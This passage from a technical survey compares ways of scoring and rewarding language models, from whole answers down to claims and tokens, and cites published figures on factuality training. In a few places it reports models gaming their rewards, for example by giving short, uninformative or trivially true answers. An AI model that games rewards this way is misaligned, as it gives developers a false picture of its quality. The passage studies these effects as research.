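The researchers also tested how much the unit of the update matters, using programming problems with error messages and failed tests as feedback. They compared three versions of the method on the same feedback. The first calculated advantages for the 100 most likely tokens at each position, the second only for the single most likely token, and the third averaged the advantages over the whole response. Accuracy fell with each step towards a coarser update, but even the averaged version beat GRPO, which learned only from a numerical reward. Both the richer feedback and the finer update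 therefore contributed to the full method's gain over GRPO, from 41.2% of problems solved to 48.8%.

The method works only if the model can interpret the feedback. Small models gained little over GRPO, and a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters did worse than it did with GRPO. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) addresses this dependence by also training the model to predict the feedback its actions will receive.

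Programs wrote the feedback in these tests, but Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, applied the same formula to the user's next message. When a user asked for a more formal version of an email, the words "Hey", "Quick" and "Just" got strongly negative advantages. When the next message was an unrelated question, "What is 27*4?", the advantages were close to zero.

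Four models were trained on 14,000 real conversations, selected because users had reacted to the responses. Qwen3-8B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. Qwen3-4B improved more, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but its score on hard mathematics and programming prompts fell from 9.0% to 7.8%. The two Olmo models improved only slightly.

Other models had written the responses in these conversations, so the gains might have come from imitating those responses. To check, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to imitate them directly, and its AlpacaEval win rate fell to 18.9%. They didn't test a version with one averaged advantage per response, so it is unclear how much the token-level updates added.

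Learning from users also has a safety problem. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't distinguish a helpful correction from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe answers.

### How the wording of feedback shifts the blame

Two comments with the same meaning can lead to different updates. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, studied this with a small model that solved mathematics problems and a larger model that criticised its solutions.

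When the critique quoted a wrong step before correcting it, the small model became more likely to write that step again, probably because it tended to copy text from its prompt. When the critique said a step was correct without repeating it, the step's tokens got negative advantages, because the model might have phrased it differently. The best format repeated the correct steps and replaced the wrong one with a corrected version. People often quote a mistake before explaining it, so ordinary comments may need rewording before a model can learn from them this way.

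A complete reference solution also worked less well as feedback. It gave negative advantages to tokens throughout correct solutions only because its wording and approach differed from theirs. This resembles the over-editing in the 2020 translation study.

Step-by-step critiques led to correct answers in 35.8% of attempts, compared with 30.6% for reference solutions and 19.7% for GRPO. But the test had only 30 problems with 12 attempts each, so the lead over reference solutions is 19 correct answers out of 360. The researchers also used the same problems to pick each method's best checkpoint.

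Some tokens get credit just because they are common in good answers. In a programming example from Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, the phrase "To solve this problem efficiently" received about as much credit as the choice of algorithm. Adding up the advantages helps explain why:

$$\sum_t A_t = \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x,f)}{\pi(y\mid x)}.$$

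The total measures how strongly the response and the feedback are associated, whether through the solution itself or through stock phrases. Shen and colleagues therefore process the response again with a different problem in the prompt, and subtract a tenth of each token's log-probability under that prompt. This favors tokens that would be unlikely in an answer to the other problem. They report the best overall results with this correction, mainly because it helped where ordinary self-distillation had been weak.

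Written feedback can also lead to a coarse update, with every token in a response getting the same advantage. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the model rewrites its answer after reading a critique, then learns to produce the rewrite without the critique. The advantage for each rewrite is its reward minus the average reward of the first attempts. If two of eight first attempts were correct and all eight rewrites are, each rewrite gets 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Subtracting the average of the rewrites would give zero, and the model would learn nothing from the improvement. The method outperformed ordinary GRPO on reasoning puzzles, mathematics and creative writing.

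In their programming experiment, Hübotter and colleagues also tested a simpler way to learn from rewrites, training the model to imitate its own successful answers written with feedback. The model solved 42.7% of problems this way, compared with 48.8% when it used the feedback to reassess the tokens in its original answers. This is some evidence for token-level updates, although simple imitation doesn't compare rewrites with first attempts, as Song and colleagues' method does.

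## Should a finished long answer be scored whole or in parts?

Developers use the score for a finished answer to compare answers or models, so no algorithm has to trace it back to individual tokens, as it would with a reward in training. Judges can therefore disagree about which sentence is wrong and still produce a useful score, as long as they agree on how good the answer is.

### People scoring summaries and medical answers

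*LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared two methods of scoring how faithful a summary is to its source. The 120 summaries, typically a little over 200 words long, covered science fiction stories and biomedical papers. In the first method, three annotators rated each summary as a whole, from 1 to 100 for stories and from 1 to 5 for papers. In the second, three annotators judged each clause-sized unit as faithful or not, and the score was the share of faithful units. The table shows the standard deviation of the annotators' scores for the same summary, on a 100-point scale.

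| Summaries | Whole summary rated | Units judged and averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Science fiction stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical papers | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical papers, with copying from the source limited | 11.7 | 9.3 |

The largest difference is also the least controlled, because the whole-summary ratings for stories came from an earlier study. A small spread doesn't prove that annotators agree either, since scores in a narrow range have a small spread even if annotators rank the summaries differently. Correlations avoid this problem because they don't depend on the width of the range. When Krishna and colleagues correlated the human scores for biomedical summaries with automatic metrics, the average uncertainty was 0.15 with unit judgments and 0.35 with whole ratings. Both methods ranked the summarisation systems in the same order.

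Judging a random half of the units ranked the summaries in nearly the same order as judging all of them (a Kendall correlation of 0.78 to 0.89, where 1 means the same order). The correlation is slightly inflated because the full score includes the judgments in the half. The spread between annotators also rose by 30–40%, and for biomedical papers, ratings of the whole summary were more consistent than judgments of 30% or fewer of its units.

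Scoring only a random sample of an answer's units works worst when few of them are false. If one unit in 20 is false, a random half will miss it half the time. Sampling also saves less work than it seems to, since the annotator still has to read the source. In a related test, the median time per unit was 41 seconds overall but 116 seconds for the first five units of a summary.

Scoring an answer in parts helps with some qualities but not others. In *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), six physicians judged 300 answers to patients' questions, both as a whole and sentence by sentence with the rest of the answer visible. Agreement on medical correctness was higher for sentences (kappa 0.90) than for whole answers (0.74), but agreement on relevance to the question was much lower for sentences (0.32) than for whole answers (0.71). Whether a sentence is true depends mostly on that sentence,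 but background information may be relevant only because of what follows it.

The version of kappa used here assumes that people guessing would choose each label equally often, so it can be high simply because nearly every sentence is correct. Two people who each labelled a random 95% of sentences as correct would get about 0.86. Judging sentences also took 460 seconds per answer, compared with 239 for judging the whole answer, although judging three sentences instead of six gave similar ratings.

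### Why averages agree more than labels

*LongDocFACTScore* (Bishop, Xie and Ananiadou, 2023) measured how well annotators agreed on single sentences and on the average for each summary. The annotators checked three sentences from each summary of a research paper against short passages from the paper. For papers from arXiv, a scientific archive, agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.54 for the sentence labels and 0.70 for the average label per summary. For biomedical papers, it rose from 0.76 to 0.82.

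Averaging hides disagreements about location, just as reducing marks to a share of words did in the 2020 translation study.

It also reduces random error, though this raises agreement only if some summaries are better than others overall. Let $S$ be the variance in quality between summaries, $T$ the variance between sentences of the same summary, and $N$ the variance from annotators' random errors. With $n$ sentences per summary, the agreement between two annotators' averages is roughly

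$$\frac{S + T/n}{S + T/n + N/n}.$$

If $S$ and $T$ are 1 and $N$ is 2, agreement is 0.5 for single labels and 0.67 for averages of three. If the summaries are all equally good, so that $S$ is 0 and $T$ is 2, agreement is 0.5 for both. Averaging helps when errors cluster in bad summaries, because it shrinks annotators' random errors but preserves the difference between good and bad summaries. It doesn't correct for an annotator who is always too strict.

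A developer comparing models can rely on the higher figure, but one training on the sentence labels must use the lower one. Averages can be noisy too. Bishop and colleagues calculated an alpha of only 0.61 for the averaged scores of the biomedical summaries in LongEval.

### What whole-response judges miss

An answer with a high overall rating can still contain errors. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) compares overall accuracy ratings of medical answers with separate verdicts on their sections. Among answers with at least three sections, most that received the highest possible average rating had an error in at least one section. Among shorter answers in which every section contained an error, the most common overall rating was "fully accurate".

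The length of an answer affects people's judgment. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), people who saw an incorrect AI answer had an estimated 54% chance of responding correctly when the answer was medium length, 25% when it was short and 31% when it was long.

Automated judges have similar problems. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 of them on answers averaging about 3,000 tokens. The test covers open questions, questions with retrieved documents, chat, writing and mathematics. In mathematics, the judge has to choose a correct solution over an incorrect one. In the other categories, it has to pick the best of four answers, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. GPT-4o chose the "best" answers by scoring them on weighted criteria, and Gemini 2.5 Pro confirmed the choices. Outside mathematics, the test therefore measures agreement with these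 two models rather than with people.

The best judge, a 3-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, scored 74.9%. GPT-4.1 scored 74.6% and Claude Opus 4 scored 74.4%. Huang and colleagues conclude that judges do much worse on long answers than on general ones, but their table gives mixed support for this. The same three judges scored between 72% and 77% on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark.

General-purpose models scored much lower when they rated each answer separately than when they chose among answers. GPT-4o's score fell from 61% to 41%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 74% to 41%. Huang and colleagues explain that these models often gave several answers the same rating, which the benchmark counts as a failure.

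They also tested whether an error's position in a response affects a judge's ability to detect it. Gemini 2.5 wrote responses of eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The researchers then inserted false or harmful statements into one copy of each response, and similar but acceptable statements at the same places in another copy. They inserted one statement per 1,000 tokens in each copy and produced 7,200 pairs.

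GPT-4o detected errors best in responses of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, and its accuracy generally fell as responses grew longer, even though longer responses contained more errors. It was also worse at finding errors in the middle than at the beginning or end. A Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters was less affected by length, but did best when errors were near the end. Huang and colleagues suggest that reward models learn to rely more on the later part of their input because the two texts in a training pair begin with the same prompt. The test included only one model of each type, so these patterns may not be general.

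More recent judges also miss local errors. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tests judges on pairs of research reports that differ in one damaged passage. GPT-5.3-Codex, the best judge of reports, scored the undamaged version higher in 47.5% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 35%. Ties again counted as failures. Judging passages or steps separately worked better than judging everything at once, particularly for structural failures that a judge could detect only by following the work across several stages.

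However, longer text isn't always harder to judge. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) splits the outputs in each of six datasets into four groups by length and finds that the effect of length on accuracy varies by dataset.

These results suggest that a single verdict on a long response is a poor way to check for isolated errors. A model might score better because its mistakes happen to fall where the judge is least likely to notice them. Developers can test for this by moving the same error to different places in a response. They can also have the judge check each section with the full response available, and ask it separately about relevance and overall structure.

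### Scoring by claims

Many evaluations of factual accuracy now score units smaller than a sentence. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found in *FActScore* that sentences in biographies written by ChatGPT contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. A single true-or-false verdict on a mixed sentence is misleading because it misjudges part of the sentence.

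FActScore divides a response into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information. It checks each fact against a chosen source, such as Wikipedia, and calculates the share that the source supports. When people checked biographies written by three systems, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which uses a search engine, 71.5%. Facts later in a biography were less likely to be correct, so checking only the first few sentences would have made the models look more accurate.

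This share measures precision and does not account for missing information. SAFE, a method from 2024, adds a measure of recall based on a fixed number of expected facts. It also rewrites vague claims to make sense on their own, removes those it classifies as irrelevant, and checks the rest with Google Search.

*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) uses the same recall measure but extracts claims differently. It leaves out opinions, advice and other text that can't be verified, and it keeps details such as dates and places in the claim they belong to. It counts a claim as supported only if the search results support every part of it.

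If a response contains $C$ claims, of which $s$ are supported, and the expected number is $K$, its precision and recall are

$$P = \frac{s}{C}, \qquad R_K = \min\!\left(\frac{s}{K},\, 1\right).$$

The combined score is their harmonic mean, which is low if either of them is low:

$$F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}.$$

If no claims are supported, the score is zero. As long as $s$ is no greater than $K$, the formula simplifies to $2s/(C+K)$.

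Suppose the atmosphere reply contains ten claims, eight of them supported, and $K$ is 16. Precision is 0.8, recall is 0.5 and the combined score is 0.62. A reply with a single, correct claim would have perfect precision but a combined score of only 0.12.

Suppose one of the two unsupported claims comes from the sentence "Carbon dioxide, a colourless gas that plants absorb, is the third most common gas in dry air", in which only the ranking is false. The table shows how the score changes if the extractor splits this sentence into three claims and everything else stays the same.

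| How the extractor treats the sentence | Supported claims | Precision | Recall | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One claim | 8 of 10 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Three claims, one each for the ranking, the colour and the plants | 10 of 12 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Three claims that all repeat the false ranking | 8 of 12 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

The scoring in the second row gives credit for the true details in a mostly true sentence, while the scoring in the third counts one mistake three times. An extractor produces claims like those in the third row if it repeats the mistake in each one, as in "Carbon dioxide, the third most common gas in dry air, is colourless." Repetition can also raise a score, because a true statement may be counted several times. Song and colleagues give an example in which SAFE extracted four claims from one statement about a museum, beginning with "Longwood House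 is a place" and adding a little more information each time.

*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) measured how the method of extracting claims affects the FActScore of biographies of 500 people written by each of 12 models. Across methods, the same biographies contained between 20.2 and 43.5 claims on average, and the average FActScore ranged from 24.1% to 35.3%. Most of that range came from one method based on grammatical analysis, which often produced claims that the original sentence hadn't made. It also ranked ChatGPT above GPT-4, while all the others put GPT-4 first. The other methods gave average scores between 33.0% and 35.3%, and the ones that extracted the fewest and the most claims both gave 33.0%. Averages over thousands of texts may therefore be fairly stable even if the score of a single answer isn't.

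The choice of $K$ can matter even more. *HalluLens* (2025) cites results in which GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 with $K = 64$ and 66.4 with $K = 178$. Song and colleagues set $K$ to the median number of claims the compared models produce for each type of task, while *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims. With either rule, adding a more verbose model to the comparison can raise $K$ and lower the other models' scores.

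Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, try to keep a claim's context without failing the whole claim for one wrong detail. They split each claim into a core statement and qualifiers, such as a date or place, and count each as one unit. A sentence that gives a country's population correctly but names the wrong year gets one point out of two. Repeated units count only once. On 157 biographies, TriQua's average error compared with human scores was 0.082, slightly lower than VeriScore's 0.090. However, the human scores came from counting atomic facts, which favours a method that also uses small units.

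None of these formulas measures whether a claim is worth including, so obvious or repetitive statements can produce a high precision score, as *Core* (2024) shows.

### Scoring by marked errors

Translation researchers often count errors instead of correct claims. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), the scheme Riley and colleagues studied, a professional translator marks each error and records its category and severity. Each error adds penalty points that depend mainly on its severity, and the score is the total of these points rather than an overall rating from the translator. If a major error adds five points and a minor one adds one, a paragraph with one major and three minor errors gets eight points.

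This avoids dividing correct text into claims, but a longer text can receive more penalties. That matters less in translation, where all the systems translate the same source. For answers to open questions, a total penalty would favour short answers, as rewards based only on errors do in training.

The total also depends on how carefully the annotators looked for errors. When Riley and colleagues' translators reviewed their own marks, they added more than they deleted, which raised the number of marked errors by about 19% for Chinese to English and 31% for English to German. When they reviewed a colleague's marks, the number rose by about a third. If the mix of severities stayed the same, the penalty would rise by the same percentages, even though the translation hadn't changed. Scores are therefore comparable only if annotators check every system's output the same number of times.

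A second pass also made the scores more consistent. Riley and colleagues checked how often two independent sets of marks agreed on which of two translations was better, or that the two were tied. Agreement rose from about 57% after one pass to about 65% after two for English to German, and from about 53% to 57% for Chinese to English.

A model can mark the errors first. Translators who started from a model's marks kept only about 48% of them unchanged, and the number of marked errors more than doubled after their review. Even so, their final marks agreed better with carefully reviewed human marks than those of translators who started from nothing. They also took less time, by 12% for Chinese to English and 2% for English to German.

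### How much should each error count?

Suppose two answers about roasting chicken each contain 20 claims. Answer A has one error, a claim that the meat is ready at 47 °C. Answer B has three errors, all wrong publication dates for cookbooks. Which answer scores higher depends on how the verdicts on the claims are combined.

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of claims that are correct | 95% | 85% | A |
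| Fail if any claim is wrong | Fail | Fail | Neither |
| Penalty of 10 for a dangerous error and 1 for a trivial one | 10 | 3 | B |
| Fail only if an error is dangerous | Fail | Pass | B |

The first rule treats a dangerous temperature and a wrong date as equally serious. Min and colleagues (FActScore) and Krishna and colleagues (LongEval) acknowledge that they also give every unit the same weight. A fatal error also lowers the share of correct claims less in a longer answer. In an answer with 200 claims, the wrong temperature would lower the score by only half a percentage point.

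Bologna and colleagues used the second rule to combine sentence verdicts on medical correctness, so one incorrect sentence made the whole answer incorrect. For relevance, they accepted an answer if at least one sentence was relevant. The strict rule suits medical advice but becomes less reliable as answers get longer. If a judge wrongly rejects 3% of correct sentences, a fully correct answer has a 17% chance of failing if it has six sentences and 60% if it has 30.

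Penalty points solve the problem only if the weights are right. Answer B wins here only if a dangerous error is penalized more than three times as heavily as a trivial one.

Developers can learn the weights from people's choices. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) scored pairs of long answers on nine qualities and fitted a model to predict which answer people preferred. Coherence and completeness got the largest weights, while factual accuracy got a moderate one. But these weights reflect what readers responded to, and readers may not have noticed the errors. A developer who used them to score medical answers could reward a well-organised answer that recommends a dangerous dose.

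Krishna and colleagues point out that importance is hard to define consistently across subjects and depends on the reader. The last rule in the table needs less precision, because judges only have to decide whether an error is dangerous, not how many trivial errors it is worth. An evaluator can apply that rule first and then use the share of correct claims to compare the answers that pass. But the rule works only if someone records severity when judging each part, because severity can't be worked out later from a list of errors marked only as "wrong".

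## For factual accuracy, should the reward go to claims, sentences or the whole answer?

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every response the model writes during training, and there are far too many for people to judge. For factual accuracy, software can supply the scores by comparing the text with web pages or other documents. Researchers have therefore tried scoring units of many sizes, from the whole answer down to single words.

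### Three designs

The first design gives a claim-based score to the whole response. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, describe a method that later work calls FactGRPO. If a response contains $T$ checkable claims and the evidence supports $F$ of them, the reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}(y \succ y_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first term is close to the share of correct claims, and the second rewards detail. The third adds $\mu$ if a language model prefers the answer $y$ to $y_{\text{ref}}$, an answer from a reference model. This term is meant to keep answers relevant. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

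CorVer, the method in *Beyond Math and Code*, gives each sentence its own reward. A small model picks out a subject and an object from the sentence, and an index of Wikipedia returns the number of times they occur close together. The sentence reward $r$ is −0.2 if they never do, −0.1 for one to four times, 0 for five to 19 and +0.1 for 20 or more. Token $t$ then gets

$$R_t = \lambda_a R_{\text{answer}} + \lambda_f R_{\text{format}} + \lambda_c\, r_{s(t)},$$

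where $s(t)$ is the sentence that contains the token. The first two terms score the complete response for a correct final answer and the right format.

The third design is a single all-or-nothing verdict. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, call theirs a binary retrieval-augmented reward, or Binary RAR:

$$R = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if nothing in the response contradicts the retrieved documents,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

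A language model makes this judgment by comparing the complete response with eight retrieved passages, without splitting it into claims.

Suppose the atmosphere reply contains twenty claims and only the one about carbon dioxide is false. The first term of the FactGRPO reward is 19/21, or 0.90, and it applies to the false words as well as the true ones. Binary RAR gives the whole reply 0. CorVer would probably give the false sentence +0.1 if the small model picked the pair "carbon dioxide" and "atmosphere", because those words often appear together.

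The scoring rules also differ in how they treat doubtful claims. Suppose a model could add one more claim, with probability $p$ of being correct.

| Scoring rule | When the extra claim raises the expected reward |
|---|---|
| Share of claims that are correct | If $p$ is higher than the share without it |
| Number of correct claims, minus a fixed cost for every claim | If $p$ is higher than the cost |
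| All or nothing | Never |

Under the last rule, adding a claim multiplies the chance of a reward by $p$, so it can't raise it. This strongly discourages doubtful claims but gives no incentive to include useful ones.

### Binary RAR against a claim-based reward

Chen, Asai and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models with Binary RAR and, for comparison, with a reward based on VeriScore's claim checks. The table shows the share of claims that were false, averaged over biographies and a second set of topics, and the scores on two tests of general answer quality. Each cell gives the 8B model's result first, then the 4B model's.

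| Reward | False claims (%) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.9 / 66.2 | 54.7 / 41.7 | 18.7 / 12.6 |
| Claim-based | 40.6 / 46.9 | 42.2 / 38.4 | 14.9 / 11.7 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5 / 37.7 | 53.9 / 43.0 | 17.9 / 12.5 |

Binary RAR removed more false claims and reduced general quality much less, especially on the 8B model. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model mostly dropped false ones.

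GRPO applied both rewards to whole responses, so this experiment compares two scoring rules and doesn't test whether credit should go to smaller units.

The claim-based reward used in the comparison may also have been weak. Chen, Asai and colleagues describe it as the share of supported claims, apparently without FactGRPO's terms for detail and relevance. They found that it led to irrelevant facts and vague, trivially true statements, which those terms are meant to prevent. They also stopped training when a model lost more than 10% on any general benchmark, but the claim-based 8B model lost about 23% on AlpacaEval, so this rule evidently didn't protect it in the same way. On the 8B model, Binary RAR's lead in accuracy came almost entirely from biographies, where 45.8% of claims were false, against 51.7% with the claim-based reward. On the other topics, the figures were 29.2% and 29.5%.

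Making the reward yes-or-no was not enough by itself to preserve general quality, which still declined when the researchers gave a reward of 1 to any response with a VeriScore of at least 0.5. Quality also declined when they rewarded the share of claims that the documents didn't contradict, or used the verifier's 0-to-10 rating of factual accuracy as the reward.

*Only Say What You Know* includes another group's rerun of both rewards on four models, scored with VeriScore's combination of precision and recall. The two rewards' average scores over five sets of questions were within 0.7 points of each other on every model. On Llama 3.1 8B, both rewards raised the score from 61.5 to about 68. On the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3, both changed it by less than one point.

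The biography results are hard to reconcile with the first study. If the expected number of claims is 20, cutting the number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6 without changing how many are correct should raise the combined score from about 0.35 to 0.51. But in the rerun, Qwen3-8B's biography score went from 39.9 to 40.1 out of 100. The two groups may have used different training questions or settings. The rerun's main comparison also omits general quality, where Binary RAR's advantage had been largest.

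### Does a strict verdict make models say less?

Binary RAR depends on the penalty for moving away from the starting model. When Chen, Asai and colleagues set this penalty too low, the model earned its reward with short, uninformative answers, and tripling the penalty solved the problem.

In *BALTO*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that an all-or-nothing reward removed useful content. They studied answers that had to stay faithful to supplied documents, which is a narrower task than being right about the world. They compared the all-or-nothing reward with one based on the share of correct claims, using the same automated judge for both. The share-based reward preserved more information in five of six tests and produced more error-free answers in four. On RAGTruth, a set of document-based tasks, the 4B model scored 21% for informativeness with the all-or-nothing reward and 51% with the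 share-based one. The training objective, as written in the paper, has no penalty for moving away from the starting model, which may explain why the result is the opposite of Binary RAR's.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, tried to reward useful content directly. Two language models wrote a rubric for each question, listing the points that a good answer must cover and some optional ones, and a third model merged the lists. For the atmosphere question, the required points might be nitrogen, oxygen and argon. The coverage score $C$ is 0.8 times the share of required points covered. Optional points can add up to 0.2, but only after the answer covers every required point. The full reward is

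$$R = 0.5\,G + 0.4\,C + 0.1\,P,$$

where $G$ is 1 if every sentence has support and 0 otherwise, and $P$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the starting model. All three scores apply to the whole response. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B.

| Reward | Answers with full support (%) | Rubric coverage (%) | Claims per answer | Creative writing win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
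| None (starting model) | 21.4 | 45.9 | 16.0 | 20.8 |
| Support only | 41.2 | 33.4 | 11.7 | 10.8 |
| Rubric only | 9.7 | 54.6 | 36.0 | 37.6 |
| Support, rubric and preference | 27.3 | 49.9 | 24.9 | 29.2 |

Rewarding support alone nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers, but the answers covered less and the model became worse at creative writing. On a second model, this reward cut the number of claims per answer from 19.4 to 8.6. Rewarding the rubric alone produced longer answers with more errors. Only the mixed reward improved both support and performance on unrelated tasks for both models, though on Qwen3-4B it improved support less than a third as much as rewarding support alone did.

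The support-only reward resembles Binary RAR but is stricter. It fails an answer if any sentence lacks support, whereas Binary RAR fails an answer only if it contradicts the evidence. A true statement that the retrieved documents don't mention would therefore fail an answer under the support-only reward but not under Binary RAR.

### Giving credit to the sentence

The CorVer paper used Llama 3.2 3B to test the effect of giving each sentence its own reward. One version averaged the sentence rewards into a single score for the whole response, and another left them out. The figures below are average accuracies over five sets of short factual questions.

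| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.3 |
| Rewards for the answer and format only | 32.6 |
| Sentence rewards averaged over the response | 35.5 |
| Sentence rewards given to their own sentences | 37.7 |

Adding the corpus signal raised accuracy by 2.9 points, even when it was averaged into one reward for the whole answer. Giving each sentence its own reward added another 2.2 points. This second gain appeared on all five sets, but nearly half of it came from TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions about common misconceptions.

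The signal is crude. The CorVer paper reports a manual check of 700 sentences, in which 24% of those whose subject and object never occurred together were correct, and 19% of those with 20 or more joint occurrences were wrong. The signal's main attraction is speed. Training took under two hours on average, compared with ten hours for FSPO, which uses a language model to check each sentence against evidence.

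CorVer was also tested almost entirely on short answers. The model writes out some reasoning first, but the main score depends only on the final answer. In a separate check of the reasoning, the share of supported facts rose from 83.7% to 85.0%, but there were fewer than two facts per response, too few to show how the method would work on an answer of several paragraphs.

Huang and Chen (2024), in *FactAlign*, tested sentence feedback on much longer answers. They used Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), a relative of DPO that learns from texts labelled good or bad instead of pairs. Their loss combines two levels:

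$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{response}} + 2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sentence}}.$$

A response counts as good if its combined score for precision and recall, with 100 expected claims, is above 0.75. A sentence counts as good only if the evidence supports every claim in it. After one round of training on Gemma 2B, the combined score was 77.1 with the sentence loss and 73.1 without it. Precision was 78.4% with the sentence loss and 73.3% without it.

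This suggests that sentence labels helped, but the comparison changes more than the unit of feedback. The training data included general chat responses, so removing the sentence loss also reduced the weight of factual accuracy in training. The sentence loss also sometimes made training unstable.

FactAlign's main result comes more from longer answers than from better accuracy. Over three rounds, the combined score rose from 61.7 to 86.5, but precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%, while the average number of claims per answer doubled from 67 to 135.

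### Penalizing a false claim or only its wrong words

A false claim often contains only one or two wrong words. In "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024", perhaps only the figure is wrong. BALTO, the method from Li, Guo and colleagues, has a language model check each claim and then locate the smallest part responsible for the error. If a response has $N^-$ wrong tokens and $N^+$ tokens in supported claims, the advantage of token $t$ is

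$$A_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the token is wrong,}\\ N^-/N^+ & \text{if it belongs to a supported claim,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If an answer has two wrong tokens and 40 supported ones, each supported token gets +0.05, so the positive and negative amounts cancel. In an answer without errors, every token gets zero advantage, so the model isn't rewarded for adding more safe claims.

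The researchers varied this design on FinLLM-Eval, a set of financial questions with source documents. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. Informativeness measures how well an answer preserves the information in the starting model's answer.

| Training | Answers without unsupported claims (%) | Informativeness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of correct claims, given to the whole response | 91.7 | 51.1 |
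| BALTO | 92.5 | 57.9 |
| BALTO, with the penalty on every token of a false claim | 82.4 | 46.8 |
| BALTO, without positive advantages | 78.2 | 36.1 |
| BALTO, with 20% of supported tokens labelled wrong | 76.5 | 43.4 |

BALTO did best, but it lost its lead over the whole-response reward when the penalty covered complete claims. Both versions used the same verdicts on claims, so a smaller unit helped only when the penalty fell on the right words. Labelling correct words as wrong did even more damage. That matters in practice because a human check found that the judge was wrong about roughly 19% of the claims it marked as unsupported.

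The comparison with the whole-response reward doesn't isolate the effect of the unit, because BALTO also balances its rewards and doesn't compare responses within a group. On two of the three datasets, every training method that Li, Guo and colleagues tested, including BALTO, lowered the 4B model's overall score. They calculate this score by multiplying the share of error-free answers by informativeness, and they give the untrained model full marks for informativeness.

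Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, reward claims in a different way. Their method, CURE, trains a model to list its claims with a confidence for each before writing the answer. The factual reward is

$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{N} (z_k - 0.6),$$

where $z_k$ is 1 if claim $k$ is correct and 0 if not. A correct claim adds 0.4 and a false one subtracts 0.6, so an extra claim pays off on average only if it is more than 60% likely to be correct. The whole output gets −1 if its claims are irrelevant, impossible to verify or inconsistent with the model's reasoning.

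This reward is based on judgments of individual claims, but the formula gives one total per response, so true and false claims in the same list get the same advantage. Training applies the reward only to the tokens in the list of claims, leaving out the confidence values.

The claim reward also contributed little to CURE's results. An earlier stage trained Llama 3.1 8B to match its stated confidence to the facts, using pairs of outputs with the same claims but different confidence values. That stage raised accuracy on biographies from 49.2% to 64.7%, and the claim reward then raised it to 65.9%. On FactBench, a more varied set of questions, the earlier stage raised accuracy from 78.1% to 82.5%, and the claim reward then raised it to 84.4%. Most of the gain came before the claim reward was applied, although by then there was also less left to improve.

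### An attempt to reproduce five methods

Most of these results come from the methods' developers, who used different models, questions and judges. In October 2026, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reported an independent attempt to reproduce five methods, including FactAlign and FactGRPO. The others were FLAME, which builds preference pairs from the share of correct claims, and KnowRL and FAITH, which mainly target short answers.

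None of the published results reproduced in full. FLAME again improved accuracy, but its win rate on AlpacaEval was 37.7% instead of the published 51.2%. FactAlign's released model beat its starting model by 2.7 points, but a retrained version did 2.6 points worse than its starting model, whereas the original paper reports a gain of 24.8. The researchers who retrained it had left out the general chat data, and Huang and Chen had also found no gain without that data.

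The team then trained Llama 3.1 8B with each of the five methods and tested the resulting models on the same questions. None was clearly better than the model without this training. The table shows the precision of long answers, first counting every supported claim and then only those relevant to the question. Alpaca-Fact is a set of general requests that call for facts.

| Model | Biographies, all claims (%) | Biographies, relevant only (%) | Alpaca-Fact, all claims (%) | Alpaca-Fact, relevant only (%) |
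|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.1 | 28.3 | 61.8 | 49.1 |
| FLAME | 33.8 | 29.4 | 62.1 | 50.0 |
| FactAlign | 34.3 | 28.4 | 59.8 | 48.4 |
| KnowRL | 28.1 | 23.7 | 58.2 | 47.1 |
| FactGRPO | 34.2 | 30.1 | 62.4 | 47.1 |

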